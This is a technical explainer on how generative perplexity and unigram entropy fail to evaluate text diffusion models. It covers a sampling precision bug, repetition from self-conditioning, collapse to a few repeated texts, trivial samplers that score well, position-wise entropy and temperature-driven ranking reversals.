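This limit matters in a masked diffusion model because the same draw decides both whether a position stays masked and which token it gets. It would hardly matter if the draw only chose among tokens. With N steps and the usual schedule, a position has only a 1/N chance of getting a token at the first step. If the model gives a word a probability of 1%, its chance in that draw is 1% divided by N.

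Zheng and colleagues derived an exact formula for the resulting error. When one option takes nearly all the probability, as the mask does here, the formula is approximately

actual chance = p × e^(−2⁻²⁴ / p)

where p is the correct chance. The number 2⁻²⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. An option with this chance wins only 37% as often as it should, and one ten times less likely almost never wins. The table applies this to the first step:

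| Number of steps | Word probability at which the word appears 37% as often as it should | Word probability at which the word almost never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.006% | 0.0006% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| 50,000 | 0.3% | 0.03% |

With 50,000 steps, the program loses words that are each unlikely but together may make up much of the model's prediction, which is why the text became less varied as the number of steps grew. The limits fall as the sampler nears its last step, because the remaining masked positions become more likely to receive a token at each step.

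The error also tends to make the program fill in predictable positions first, which reduces variety further. This happens because a position with one very likely word loses almost none of its chance of getting a token, while a position with many unlikely candidates loses a lot. Zheng and colleagues found no notable problem when models choose one position at a time and then pick its token. In that case the mask isn't among the options, so the error affects only words with a probability of roughly one in 10 million or less.

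To confirm the cause, they generated text with 2,048 steps in three ways. The third used 64-bit numbers but deliberately imposed the 32-bit limit.

| Random numbers | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit limit | 28.64 | 5.12 |

Each row averages only eight texts, but the difference is large, and imposing the limit alone reproduced it. With 64-bit numbers throughout, all the models had normal entropies of 5.60 to 5.70. The masked diffusion models lost their reported advantage, with perplexities of around 100, while the autoregressive model stayed below 40. Zheng and colleagues note that text may favor autoregressive models because it has a left-to-right order.

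Amin and colleagues measured the effect again in 2026 with MDLM, using 128 texts per setting and GPT-2 as the grader:

| Steps | Perplexity, 64-bit | Entropy, 64-bit | Perplexity, 32-bit | Entropy, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 357.6 | 5.79 | 338.7 | 5.78 |
| 64 | 154.9 | 5.71 | 107.6 | 5.62 |
| 256 | 115.5 | 5.66 | 61.5 | 5.45 |
| 1,024 | 107.1 | 5.63 | 42.5 | 5.33 |

Precision makes little difference at 16 steps, but at 1,024 steps, lower precision cuts perplexity by 60% with the same trained model. The gap grows with the number of steps, as the formula predicts. Later code uses 64-bit sampling by default, and *Beyond Masks* adopted it for all its generated text because of this problem.

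A cut-off of 5 would not have revealed the error in either of these tests, because the entropies were 5.17 and 5.33. The second is closer to the human mean than the 5.63 from correct sampling. Zheng and colleagues noticed the problem by comparing the masked models with an autoregressive model trained on the same data, watching entropy fall as the steps increased, and reading the samples.

### Why higher entropy isn't better text

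Lower entropy can accompany better writing, so a generator with higher entropy isn't always preferable. Amin and colleagues deliberately combined 32-bit sampling with a temperature of 0.9. At 256 steps, this reduced MDLM's entropy from 5.66 to 5.13, but raised its average quality rating from a language model from 4.92 to 5.99 out of 10. All five language models used as judges rated the sharper sampler higher at each of four step counts, although in seven of the 20 comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

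Nonsense can also have high entropy. If 1,024 tokens are picked uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary, hardly any will occur twice, so the entropy will be about 6.92, almost the maximum. Shuffling the words of a human article makes it unreadable but doesn't change its entropy.

*Unifusion* gives examples from trained diffusion models. The researchers adapted GPT-2 into a diffusion model that can revise any token while it writes, and compared it with other models of the same size. They show a sample from each of three generators:

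| Generator | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | What the sample contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuGPT-S, 16 steps | 494.5 | 5.51 | Strings of numbers and unrelated names |
| SEDD, masked version, 256 steps | 60.0 | 5.01 | Clock times and fragments of words |
| Unifusion-S, 256 steps | 97.8 | 5.26 | Sentences about training for the food and farming industry |

DiffuGPT-S has the highest entropy because its text is close to noise, and SEDD has the lowest perplexity because its text is repetitive, so neither measure alone ranks the most readable of the three samples first. DiffuGPT-S's perplexity of 494.5 rules it out despite its high entropy, and SEDD's lower entropy is a reason to distrust its better perplexity. The samples are weak evidence about which model is best overall, because the team chose them to illustrate this contrast and one of the three models is the team's own.

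## Which failures inside a single text does unigram entropy miss?

Unigram entropy misses any failure that leaves a text's token counts roughly unchanged, such as scrambled word order, a long passage that appears twice or a phrase that recurs too often. Scrambling raises generative perplexity but repetition lowers it, so a text with varied words and repeated passages can do well on both scores.

### What token counts leave out

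Unigram entropy ignores word order, so shuffling a text doesn't change it. A 1,024-token text with the average human entropy of 5.43 can be arranged in more than 10^2000 different orders, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

Perplexity rules out this kind of gibberish. A grader's probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the grader can't assign high probability to every order. If a generator picks an order at random, the average total loss, even under a perfect grader, is at least the logarithm of the number of orders, roughly 4,800 nats. That is 4.7 nats per token, or a perplexity above 100.

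Copying a long passage has a different effect. For a text with two halves of equal length,

entropy of the text = average entropy of the halves + divergence between the halves

The divergence is 0 if both halves use the same tokens in the same proportions, and log 2, or 0.69 nats, if they have no tokens in common. If the halves have equal entropy, overwriting one with a copy of the other lowers the text's entropy by the divergence, which is at most 0.69 nats. The drop is smaller in ordinary prose because both halves use words like "the".

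Franca and Tong report an average unigram entropy of 5.48 for human texts of 1,024 tokens, and Guo and colleagues found that entropy grew by 0.39 nats when texts doubled in length. A 512-token human passage should therefore have an entropy of about 5.1. Writing the passage twice doesn't change its token frequencies, so the repeated text should have the same entropy and pass the usual cut-off of 5. Jiang and colleagues' repeated passages, which were built almost the same way, had a perplexity of 4.63.

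### Four samplers that need no training

Franca and Tong built four samplers using only token and phrase counts from the training corpus. The samplers have no trained parameters and never use the grader.

- **Top-k** draws every token independently from the k most common tokens in the corpus, in proportion to their frequency.
- **Mirror-k** draws the first half of the text in the same way and copies it into the second half.
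- **Periodic-k** lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the text is full.
- **Phrase bank-m** picks five-token phrases at random from the m most common ones and strings them together.

None of the samplers produces readable text. On OpenWebText, the output of Periodic-400 begins with a comma and continues "the. to of and a in". The table compares the samplers with human text and with the trained generators in the October 2026 revision of the paper. The numbers in brackets are the values of k or m, first for OpenWebText and then for LM1B.

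| Source | Perplexity, OpenWebText | Entropy, OpenWebText | Perplexity, LM1B | Entropy, LM1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 56.9 | 4.33 |
| Trained generators | 19.3 to 110.5 | 5.18 to 5.64 | 72.1 to 319.9 | 4.13 to 4.39 |
| Periodic (400; 64) | 19.6 | 5.93 | 29.4 | 4.16 |
| Mirror (5,000; 5,000) | 40.8 | 5.20 | 62.0 | 3.84 |
| Phrase bank (5,000; 1,000) | 60.7 | 4.63 | 79.4 | 4.04 |
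| Top-k (64; 32) | 99.9 | 3.78 | 75.0 | 2.99 |

By perplexity, Periodic-400 beats 11 of the 12 trained generators on OpenWebText. On LM1B, Periodic-64 beats all of them and human text as well.

### Why the samplers score as they do

Copying lowers the perplexity of Periodic-400. The first 400 tokens of each text are new to the grader, and the other 624 repeat them. A score of 19.6 means that the first pass through the list has a perplexity of at most about 2,000, the value it would have if the grader predicted every repeat perfectly. The list may well be that hard for GPT-2 Large to predict, but the predictable repeats bring the average down. The entropy is high because each token appears two or three times, which puts it close to log 400, or 5.99, the maximum for 400 different tokens.

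The second half of Mirror-5000's text is an exact copy of the first, so the perplexity of the whole is the square root of the product of the two halves' perplexities. If the copied half has a perplexity between 1 and 1.4, the first half's must be between about 1,200 and 1,700. On its own, the first half would rank far below every trained generator. Adding the copy lowers the perplexity to 40.8 but doesn't change any token's share of the text, so the entropy of 5.20 is the same as that of the 512 random tokens in the first half.

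In Phrase bank, the grader can often predict the end of a phrase from its beginning, but not which phrase comes next. A perplexity of 60.7 amounts to 20.5 nats per phrase. The unigram entropy is low, probably because many of the most common phrases on web pages are overlapping pieces of the same standard notices. One sample includes "playback is unsupported on your" and several fragments of an email sign-up form, so the same words recur.

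Top-k has no copies or phrases to make it predictable, only a narrow vocabulary. When tokens are independent, no grader can achieve an average loss below the entropy of the distribution that they come from. The average entropy within a text can't exceed that value either, so for any such sampler

generative perplexity ≥ e^(unigram entropy)

For Top-64 on OpenWebText, this gives a minimum perplexity of 44. The actual perplexity is 99.9 because GPT-2 Large predicts grammatical text rather than tokens drawn at the sampler's frequencies. An independent sampler with human text's average entropy of 5.43 would have a perplexity of at least 228. A generator that samples tokens independently can therefore lower its perplexity only so far before its entropy has to fall too. Copying removes this limit, which is how Mirror and Periodic do well on both scores.

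### Which samplers the two scores catch

On OpenWebText, an entropy cut-off of 5 catches Top-k and Phrase bank but passes Mirror and Periodic. Researchers who treat human entropy as a target, as Strudel and colleagues did, would also notice Periodic-400, because its entropy of 5.93 is more than two standard deviations above the mean for individual human texts.

A shorter list solves that problem for Periodic but pushes its perplexity far below the human score of 17.1. Franca and Tong tried a range of list lengths, and those with entropies between 5.18 and 5.64, like the trained generators, had perplexities from 4.73 to 7.14. A ranking by lowest perplexity would put these lists first, although the gap from the human score shows that something is wrong. The settings in the table weren't lucky picks, since the researchers fixed them before the benchmark and neighbouring values gave similar results.

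Mirror-5000 is the hardest case to detect on OpenWebText because neither its perplexity nor its entropy looks unusual. Its scores fall between those of two trained diffusion models, LangFlow (perplexity 37.0, entropy 5.25) and FMLM (45.1 and 5.18). But on LM1B, Mirror's entropy of 3.84 is clearly too low. Each half has only 64 tokens, so the entropy can't exceed log 64, or 4.16, while human texts average 4.33. A copied half is therefore easier to detect in a short text than in a long one.

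These samplers prove that text can score well on both measures and still be unreadable. They aren't evidence that any published model writes this way, and anyone who looked at their output would immediately see the problem. All four also score badly on measures that compare whole collections of texts. Repetition in trained models is harder to notice because the individual sentences can make sense, as in the chunks that DiDi-Instruct repeats.

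### How much repetition is normal?

People repeat names, titles and set phrases, so a REP-4 above zero isn't a fault in itself. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used BBC news articles as its human reference and counted sequences of four words. The median article had a REP-4 of 0%, and 95% of articles had 1.92% or less.

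A 700-word text contains 697 four-word sequences, so 1.92% is about 13 repeats. Several of these can come from the same passage, since repeating a ten-word sentence once adds seven.

Two generated texts from the study show the difference between normal and excessive repetition. One, about a crisis discussed at the United Nations, used "the U.N. general assembly" four times in 672 words. Its REP-4 was 1.8%, and a human reporter might well repeat the name that often. The other, a first-person story about a childhood, used "sit in a row" ten times, as in "I had to sit in a row." Its REP-4 was 13.3%. The phrase is grammatical each time, but nothing in the story explains the repetition.

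### Repetition in ELF

ELF-B, the smallest of the ELF diffusion models with 105 million parameters, generated both texts. Its texts had an average REP-4 of 7.28%, or about 51 repeats in 700 words, and 90% of them exceeded the 1.92% limit. The limit may be a little strict, because ELF was trained on OpenWebText, and web pages can contain more repeated notices and headings than BBC articles do, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

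Perplexity improved as repetition increased. The first version of the paper, from July 2026, gives these figures for 1,000 texts from ELF-B, graded by GPT-2:

| REP-4 | Number of texts | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5% | 9 | 32.8 |
| 0.5 to 2% | 69 | 27.1 |
| 2 to 5% | 270 | 23.6 |
| 5 to 10% | 366 | 19.8 |
| 10 to 20% | 239 | 15.7 |
| Over 20% | 47 | 10.3 |

The rank correlation between repetition and perplexity was −0.68. Simpler language in repetitive texts could explain some of this correlation, but Jiang and colleagues' test with copied human passages shows that repetition alone lowers perplexity.

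The first version also reported that ELF-B's perplexity was 19.5 overall but 27.7 for texts within the human limit. The revised paper drops this comparison and says only that perplexity rises when repetition is reduced. The two figures came from different sets of texts, so the gap may reflect differences other than repetition. Zhang and colleagues found that ELF-B had a lower overall perplexity than ELF-M, which has 342 million parameters, but that ELF-M's was lower among texts within the human limit, at 25.2.

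Unigram entropy would barely change with repetition at this level. If the repeats are spread through a text, a REP-4 of 7% leaves it about as varied as a text 7% shorter. At the rate entropy grew with text length in Guo and colleagues' tests, that lowers entropy by about 0.04 nats, while the standard deviation between individual human texts is about 0.22. Guo and colleagues measured an entropy of 5.15 for ELF-B at its normal length, which passes the cut-off.

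A trend can be more informative than a single value. Franca and Tong generated text from ELF-B with different numbers of sampling steps. With more steps, repetition increased and entropy fell steadily, while perplexity dropped below that of human text.

### The feedback loop behind the repetition

ELF starts with a random vector for each position in the text, refines all the vectors over a series of steps (64 in this study), and converts them to tokens only at the end. At every step, the model predicts the vectors of the finished text. With a technique called self-conditioning, this prediction becomes an extra input to the next step. Self-conditioning usually improves the text, but a prediction that leans toward repetition also influences the next one.

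To test whether this causes the repetition, the researchers multiplied the returned prediction by a number between 0 and 1 and changed no other settings. The results come from the first version of the paper. The perplexities cover only texts within the human limit, so repetition can't lower them much.

| Strength of the feedback | Median REP-4 | Perplexity of texts within the human limit |
|---|---|---|
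| 0 (none) | 0.00% | 97.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.94% | 34.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.56% | 29.1 |
| 1 (normal) | 6.82% | 27.6 |

Repetition rose with the strength of the feedback. The first row is weak evidence by itself, because a model trained with feedback writes nonsense without it, and nonsense rarely repeats. But Zhang and colleagues also trained a model without self-conditioning, and it produced almost no repetition.

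They explain the effect with a simplified model of the loop. At each step, they average the model's prediction over all positions in the text, which gives a single vector. Near a repetitive state, the feedback pulls this vector toward a fixed point. Its remaining distance from that point can be split into independent directions, and each step multiplies the distance in direction i by a factor μᵢ below 1:

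distance after k steps = μᵢᵏ × starting distance

The direction with the largest factor shrinks most slowly, so it eventually accounts for most of what remains. The two largest factors were about equal halfway through generation, but by 85% of the way through, the largest was 2.7 times the second. At that ratio, the leading direction grows by a factor of about 20 relative to the second over three steps.

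As the explanation predicts, texts with predictions further along the leading direction repeated themselves more, and repetition rose during generation before levelling off. The explanation is approximate because it treats the network's response as linear and holds the rest of the process fixed. But it does show how this failure differs from a loop in an autoregressive model, where earlier tokens make later copies more likely. In ELF, the tendency to repeat builds up over successive refinement steps, before the model has chosen any tokens.

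### Reducing the repetition

The researchers then used the feedback to correct the problem without retraining the model. Their method, Attractor-Contrast-Escape, works as follows:

1. Generate 4,096 texts and rank them by REP-4.
2. Average the predictions fed back for the most repetitive quarter of texts, and do the same for the least repetitive quarter.
3. Subtract the second average from the first and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction associated with repetition.
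4. When generating new text, subtract a fixed multiple of this direction from the feedback at every step.

Subtracting the chosen direction with a multiple of 0.5 lowered ELF-B's average REP-4 from 7.28% to 4.48%, or from about 51 to 31 repeats in 700 words. The share of texts over the human limit fell from 90% to 74%, so most still repeated themselves more than nearly all BBC articles do. An automatic grammar score barely changed, from 80.2 to 80.6. Subtracting a random direction instead made repetition worse, which suggests that the choice of direction matters and that disturbing the feedback isn't enough.

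The first version used a stronger correction and tested it on other diffusion models. It also tried training ELF-B to avoid the direction. In every case perplexity got worse as repetition fell:

| Model and correction | Median REP-4 | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ELF-B, corrected while generating | 6.83% → 2.11% | 19.5 → 27.4 |
| ELF-B, trained to avoid the direction | 6.8% → 3.3% | 19.5 → 25.4 |
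| LangFlow, corrected while generating | 0.92% → 0.27% | 36.8 → 44.2 |
| Plaid, corrected while generating | 0.77% → 0.73% | 19.5 → 20.2 |

For Plaid, the correction mainly affected the worst texts. The share with a REP-4 above 5% fell from 16.0% to 10.2%.

A higher perplexity could also mean that the correction damaged the text. For ELF-B, the perplexity of texts within the human limit rose from 27.7 to 30.6, a much smaller increase than for all texts. Most of the overall rise therefore seems to come from reduced repetition, though some may come from lower quality. The stronger correction also made different texts more alike, raising a measure of their overlap from 0.09 to 0.15.

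### Invented words and contradictions

Unigram entropy can also miss failures that don't involve repetition, such as invented words. ELF chooses the token for each position independently at the last step, so it can join ordinary word pieces into words that don't exist, such as "psychloginism" and "evenfigured". In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues counted words of at least four letters that were missing from a large word-frequency list. These made up 0.65% of ELF-B's words, compared with 0.20% in BBC articles. About 90% of ELF-B's texts had at least one, compared with 7% of the articles.

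Unigram entropy can't detect invented words because it depends only on how often each token appears, not on the words the tokens form. Perplexity penalises invented words, but only slightly when they are rare. Five invented words that each added 10 nats to the total loss of a 1,024-token text would raise its perplexity by 5%.

Neither token counts nor REP-4 can detect contradictions. One of the corrected ELF-B texts had a REP-4 of 0.8%, well within the human range. Its narrator says that his father died when he was 5, then that his father died at age 25, and later that his father "also died when I was 10".

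## Why can neither score see a generator that keeps writing the same text?

Researchers compute both scores one text at a time and then average them, so neither depends on whether the texts differ. A generator that wrote the same fluent, varied article every time would have that article's perplexity and unigram entropy as its averages, and both could look better than the human averages.

### Averages of single-text scores

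Let f(x) be any score for a single text x, and G(x) the probability that the generator writes it. The generator's score is

average score = Σ G(x) × f(x)

Both scores average a value computed from each text separately. For unigram entropy, that value is the entropy of the text's token counts. For generative perplexity on texts of equal length, it is the grading model's loss per token, and researchers then exponentiate the average. A thousand different articles, each with a perplexity of 15 and an entropy of 5.4, therefore get the same two scores as a thousand copies of one of them.

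The average score of a set of texts can't be better than the best score in the set. Franca and Tong point out that a generator can therefore get the best possible average by always writing the text that scores best. When the score is loss under the grader, this is the text with the lowest loss. The same applies to ratings from people or language models, if the raters judge each text separately or compare it with a text from a fixed rival.

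Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, add that neither formula uses human text. Perplexity measures agreement with the grading model, so it can favour that model's own habits. When they used GPT-2 Large to grade text from the GPT-2 family, GPT-2 Large's own text had a perplexity of 7.5, while text from the more powerful GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 8.5.

### Two texts are enough for the best trade-off

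Reporting two scores might seem to prevent collapse, since a text that does very well on one may do badly on the other. Amin and colleagues proved that it doesn't. For any two per-text scores, a generator with at most two different texts can achieve any optimal trade-off. Their proof uses a simple picture:

1. Draw each possible text as a point, with its loss on the horizontal axis and its unigram entropy on the vertical axis.
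2. A generator's two scores are a weighted average of these points, where the weights are the probabilities of the texts. The result always lies within the polygon formed by joining the outermost points.
3. At an optimal trade-off, neither score can improve unless the other gets worse. Such a point can't lie inside the polygon, because from there a small move toward lower loss and higher entropy would still be possible.
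4. It must therefore lie on the polygon's boundary, either at a corner or on an edge between two corners. A corner is a single text, and a mixture of two texts can produce any point on an edge.

Suppose there are only four possible texts, with these made-up scores:

| Text | Loss in nats per token | Perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short loop | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| An easy but varied passage | 1.8 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
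| An ordinary article | 2.7 | 14.9 | 5.4 |
| A jumble of rare words | 4.5 | 90.0 | 6.0 |

A researcher wants the lowest perplexity with an average entropy of at least 5. The easy passage alone gives 6.0. The best possible result comes from writing the easy passage 82% of the time, the loop 18% of the time, and the ordinary article never, which gives an average entropy of 5.0 and a perplexity of 4.7.

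Requiring the average entropy to equal the human value doesn't help, because the point with the lowest loss at that entropy also lies on an edge. Adding a third per-text score, such as REP-4, only raises the number of texts needed to three. Amin and colleagues note that a stronger grader doesn't help either. It moves the points, but the generator's scores are still averages of them.

The proof covers all conceivable generators. In practice, researchers choose among the settings of a trained model, and perhaps none of those settings brings the model close to writing only two texts. The proof therefore shows that the two scores wouldn't reveal a total collapse, not that tuning will cause one.

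### Three texts can match any pair of scores

Jiang and colleagues proved a related result that covers ordinary scores as well as optimal ones. For any generator whose texts all have the same length, there is a generator that produces at most three of those texts and has exactly the same perplexity and average unigram entropy.

The proof removes texts one at a time while keeping the total probability, the average loss and the average entropy fixed. If a generator uses four or more texts, there are more probabilities to adjust than conditions to meet, so probability can always be shifted between the texts without changing any of the three quantities. The shift can continue until one text's probability reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most three texts.

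The result also applies to human writing. A generator could match OpenWebText's average scores by writing only three passages from it, with the right probabilities. Its joint entropy would be at most log 3, or 1.10 nats per text, however many texts the original source could produce.

Generating more samples doesn't solve the problem. A hundred times as many texts would make both averages about ten times as precise, but the varied source and its three-text imitation have the same true averages. The two sources differ in how often they repeat a text, and averaging discards that information.

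### Tests with copied and edited human text

Jiang and colleagues tested how the scores respond to a gradual loss of variety. They built collections of 512 human texts, each 128 tokens long, with fewer and fewer distinct texts in each collection. The figures are averages over three separate sets of texts.

| Collection | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 512 different texts | 25.96 | 4.275 |
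| 256 texts, two copies of each | 25.94 | 4.274 |
| 64 texts, eight copies of each | 25.69 | 4.273 |
| One selected text, 512 copies | 2.46 | 4.419 |

Cutting the number of distinct texts by seven-eighths changed perplexity by about 1% and barely changed entropy. The last row differs because the researchers chose the text with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2 Large from among those with at least average entropy.

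They also built collections of 512 texts of 1,024 tokens each, all from OpenWebText passages:

| Collection | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered human texts | 15.14 | 5.443 |
| One selected passage, copied 512 times | 6.43 | 5.735 |
| A different passage repeated within each text | 4.63 | 5.264 |
| Unrelated, easily predicted passages stitched together | 11.51 | 5.596 |
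| A mixture of repeated and randomly stitched texts | 11.32 | 5.437 |

All four altered collections have better perplexity than human text, and all pass the usual entropy cut-off of 5. The copied passage, found by searching only 512 candidates, beats human text on both scores.

The perplexity of 6.43 is far enough below the human reference to make a careful reader suspicious, but it is that low because of the passage the researchers chose to copy. If they had copied a passage with average scores, both results would have looked normal.

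The stitched texts show a different problem. Each consists of fragments of roughly 256 tokens, taken from the 5% of texts with the lowest loss, and one jumps from Android development to professional football. Each text has only about three joins, so the few surprising tokens there add little to its average loss. The change of subject also brings in new words, which tends to raise entropy. Choosing easy passages matters, since the randomly stitched texts in the mixture had a perplexity of 22.16, well above the human score.

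In the mixture, two faults cancel each other out:

| Part of the mixture | Number of texts | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that repeat a passage | 205 | 4.14 | 5.118 |
| Randomly stitched texts | 307 | 22.16 | 5.650 |
| Whole mixture | 512 | 11.32 | 5.437 |

The repeated texts have too little entropy and the stitched texts have too much, so the average is within 0.006 nats of the human value, even though none of the 512 texts is an unaltered human passage. Plotting the perplexity of each text would probably reveal two groups, which a single average can't show.

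The last collection imitates a generator that has learned one template. The researchers made 512 different versions of a single article by changing its names and numbers. All the versions have the same token at 986 of their 1,024 positions. They also have the same unigram entropy, since consistently swapping one name for another changes which tokens occur but not how often each occurs. In a separate run with 1,024 versions, the template had a perplexity of 5.54 and an entropy of 5.242, compared with 14.91 and 5.436 for human text.

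A search for exact duplicates wouldn't find the template, and small changes to copied text can also defeat it. When Jiang and colleagues added a different number to the end of each copy in a collection built from 64 texts, the rate of exact duplicates fell to zero.

### Replacing texts with copies

Kornhardt and colleagues tested the same weakness with two non-overlapping sets of 3,000 OpenWebText sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. They kept one set as a reference and gradually replaced sequences in the other with copies of a single sequence. By the end, generative perplexity had improved from 14.1 to 8.9, while unigram entropy stayed at 5.437, varying by no more than about 0.001. Their own measure of the distance between the two sets rose sharply.

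Perplexity improved because the copied sequence scored better than the average text. When every text is a copy, the collection has that sequence's perplexity, so the sequence must have scored 8.9. When half the texts are copies, the average loss should be midway between its values with no copies and with all copies, which gives a perplexity of √(14.1 × 8.9), or 11.2. Entropy stayed constant because the copied sequence happened to be about as varied as the average text.

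Copying therefore doesn't lower perplexity by itself. If the copied sequence had scored 20, perplexity would have risen from 14.1 to 20 as copies replaced the rest of the collection. The experiment shows that neither score detects the copying.

### A trained model whose texts grow alike

These collections are artificial, but Franca and Tong found a milder version of the problem in a trained model. CoBit-M, a diffusion model that represents tokens as strings of bits, had the lowest perplexity (19.3) of the 12 trained generators they tested on OpenWebText. Its unigram entropy was 5.39, close to the 5.48 of human text.

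But CoBit-M's texts had far too much in common. On a scale where 1 means identical texts, the average overlap between their short word sequences was 0.545, compared with 0.050 for human texts and at most 0.137 for the other trained generators. As CoBit-M took more sampling steps, its perplexity improved but the overlap rose sharply. It also had the worst average rank of the 12 on six measures that compare whole collections with human text.

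Ratings of single texts didn't reveal the problem either. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter language model, compared pairs of texts from different generators and ranked CoBit-M third of the 12 generators.

### Comparing texts position by position

Franca and Tong recommend also reporting position-wise entropy, which compares different texts. It is the average of the entropy of all the texts' first tokens, the entropy of their second tokens, and so on for every position. If a generator always writes the same text, each position always has the same token, so the position-wise entropy is zero.

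Three toy generators that write three-word texts show how this differs from the other entropies. All values are in nats.

| Generator | Unigram entropy | Position-wise entropy | Joint entropy of the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "the cat sat" | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes "the cat sat" or "a dog ran", equally often | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Chooses "the" or "a", then "cat" or "dog", then "sat" or "ran", each independently | 1.10 | 0.69 | 2.08 |

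Unigram entropy is the same for all three generators because every text has three different words. Position-wise entropy shows that the first generator has collapsed, but it doesn't distinguish the second, which can write two texts, from the third, which can write eight.

A generator that chooses from K fixed texts has a position-wise entropy of at most log K, because the choice of text determines the token at every position. The limit is 0.69 for two texts, 1.10 for three and 4.16 for 64. Position-wise entropy would therefore detect the generators in both proofs. It would also detect the template collection, where 986 positions never change and the other 38 each have an entropy of at most log 512, or 6.24, so the average is at most 0.23. Periodic-400, the sampler that repeats a fixed list of common tokens, has a unigram entropy of 5.93 and a position-wise entropy of zero.

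The number of texts limits the measured position-wise entropy. A collection of 1,024 texts has only 1,024 tokens at each position, so its entropy can't exceed log 1,024, or 6.93. With 100 texts, the limit is 4.61. Franca and Tong therefore compare only collections of the same size.

### Why this can't correct perplexity exactly

Generative perplexity rewards low joint entropy, which nobody can estimate reliably from about a thousand long texts. Position-wise entropy is much easier to estimate, so it might seem a good substitute to subtract from the score. The two are related by

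H(G) = n × position-wise entropy − total correlation

where H(G) is the joint entropy and n is the number of tokens in a text. Total correlation measures how strongly the tokens at different positions depend on one another. It is zero when every position is independent, as in the third toy generator. In the second, it is 3 × 0.69 − 0.69, or 1.39 nats, because the first word determines the other two. It is never negative, so n times the position-wise entropy is an upper limit on the joint entropy.

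Subtracting the joint entropy per token from the logarithm of generative perplexity would leave only the KL divergence from the generator to the grader. Subtracting position-wise entropy instead gives

log(generative perplexity) − position-wise entropy = [KL(G‖R) − total correlation] / n

The adjusted score can therefore improve either because the generator has moved closer to the grader or because its tokens depend more strongly on one another. Some dependence is normal, since grammar and subject matter connect the words in a text, but rigid copying also increases it.

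Franca and Tong tried the adjustment by dividing each generator's perplexity by the exponential of its position-wise entropy. This removed the advantage of writing the same text every time. Periodic-400 kept its score of 19.6, while the scores of more varied generators fell substantially.

However, the adjustment also favoured Mirror, the sampler that copies 512 random tokens into the second half of each text. Mirror has the same position-wise entropy as a sampler that draws all 1,024 tokens independently, but only half the joint entropy. If the position-wise entropy is 6 nats, the joint entropy is 3 nats per token, so the adjustment subtracts 3 nats too much and makes the perplexity about 20 times too low. In the test, Mirror's adjusted score was better than that of every trained diffusion model. Franca and Tong therefore treat position-wise entropy mainly as a separate check on diversity,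 and suggest the adjusted score only where a benchmark must keep using generative perplexity.

Position-wise entropy can still fail as a separate check when texts are copies that start at different points. Suppose Periodic-400 began each text at a random place in its list. Every position would then be equally likely to hold any of the 400 tokens, and the position-wise entropy would rise from zero to log 400, or 5.99 nats per token. The joint entropy would be 5.99 nats for the whole text, because the starting point would determine all 1,024 tokens.

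## How much does a small change in entropy matter?

A slightly lower sampling temperature can cut a diffusion model's generative perplexity by a quarter while its unigram entropy falls by only 0.1 nats. Adjusting a setting can therefore reverse the ranking of two generators even when both have normal entropies. But lower entropy doesn't always mean worse or less varied text. In one experiment that used language models as raters, scores for both quality and variety rose as entropy fell.

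### Three models, each of which can come first

Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2025) first reported such reversals in *CANDI*. They compared their diffusion model, also called CANDI, with MDLM and Duo on OpenWebText. MDLM learns to restore masked tokens, Duo learns to correct randomly replaced ones, and CANDI keeps some tokens intact and adds continuous noise to the rest. The researchers ran the comparison three times, at temperatures between 0.875 and 1.0, and the ranking was completely different each time.

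In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath and colleagues give the entropies behind these rankings. The table shows them for 64 sampling steps, with temperatures in brackets.

| | MDLM | Duo | CANDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 5.42 (0.925) | 5.57 (1.0) | 5.33 (0.875) |
| Second comparison | 5.69 (1.0) | 5.28 (0.9) | 5.58 (0.925) |
| Third comparison | 5.32 (0.9) | 5.57 (1.0) | 5.62 (0.95) |

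All nine values are above the usual cut-off of 5, and only 5.69 is more than one standard deviation from the human mean. A different model has the lowest entropy in each comparison. The gaps were sometimes much larger with fewer steps. At eight steps in the second comparison, MDLM had an entropy of 5.89 and Duo had 5.07, so not every reversal came from a small difference.

An interactive plot in Pynadath and colleagues' blog post of March 2026 gives perplexities for 128 steps. Combining its points shows that any of the three models can come first:

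| Unigram entropy | Duo | MDLM | CANDI | Lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.43 for all three | 57.3 | 60.6 | 67.0 | Duo |
| 5.30 for MDLM, 5.43 for the others | 57.3 | 43.8 | 67.0 | MDLM |
| 5.25 for CANDI, 5.43 for the others | 57.3 | 60.6 | 44.8 | CANDI |

An entropy drop of 0.13 nats takes MDLM from second to first, and a drop of 0.18 takes CANDI from last to first. The trained models are the same in every row.

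Using one temperature for every model wouldn't solve the problem. Pynadath and colleagues point out that people already run the same autoregressive model at different temperatures for different tasks, so there is little reason to expect one setting to suit several kinds of model.

### How far one model can move

Amin and colleagues ran a version of MDLM at seven temperatures. These are the results for 128 steps with 64-bit sampling, 128 texts per setting and GPT-2 as the grader:

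| Temperature | Unigram entropy | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 6.01 | 461.7 |
| 1.05 | 5.83 | 225.8 |
| 1.00 | 5.67 | 121.4 |
| 0.95 | 5.50 | 71.9 |
| 0.90 | 5.31 | 44.3 |
| 0.85 | 5.11 | 29.0 |
| 0.80 | 4.88 | 20.3 |

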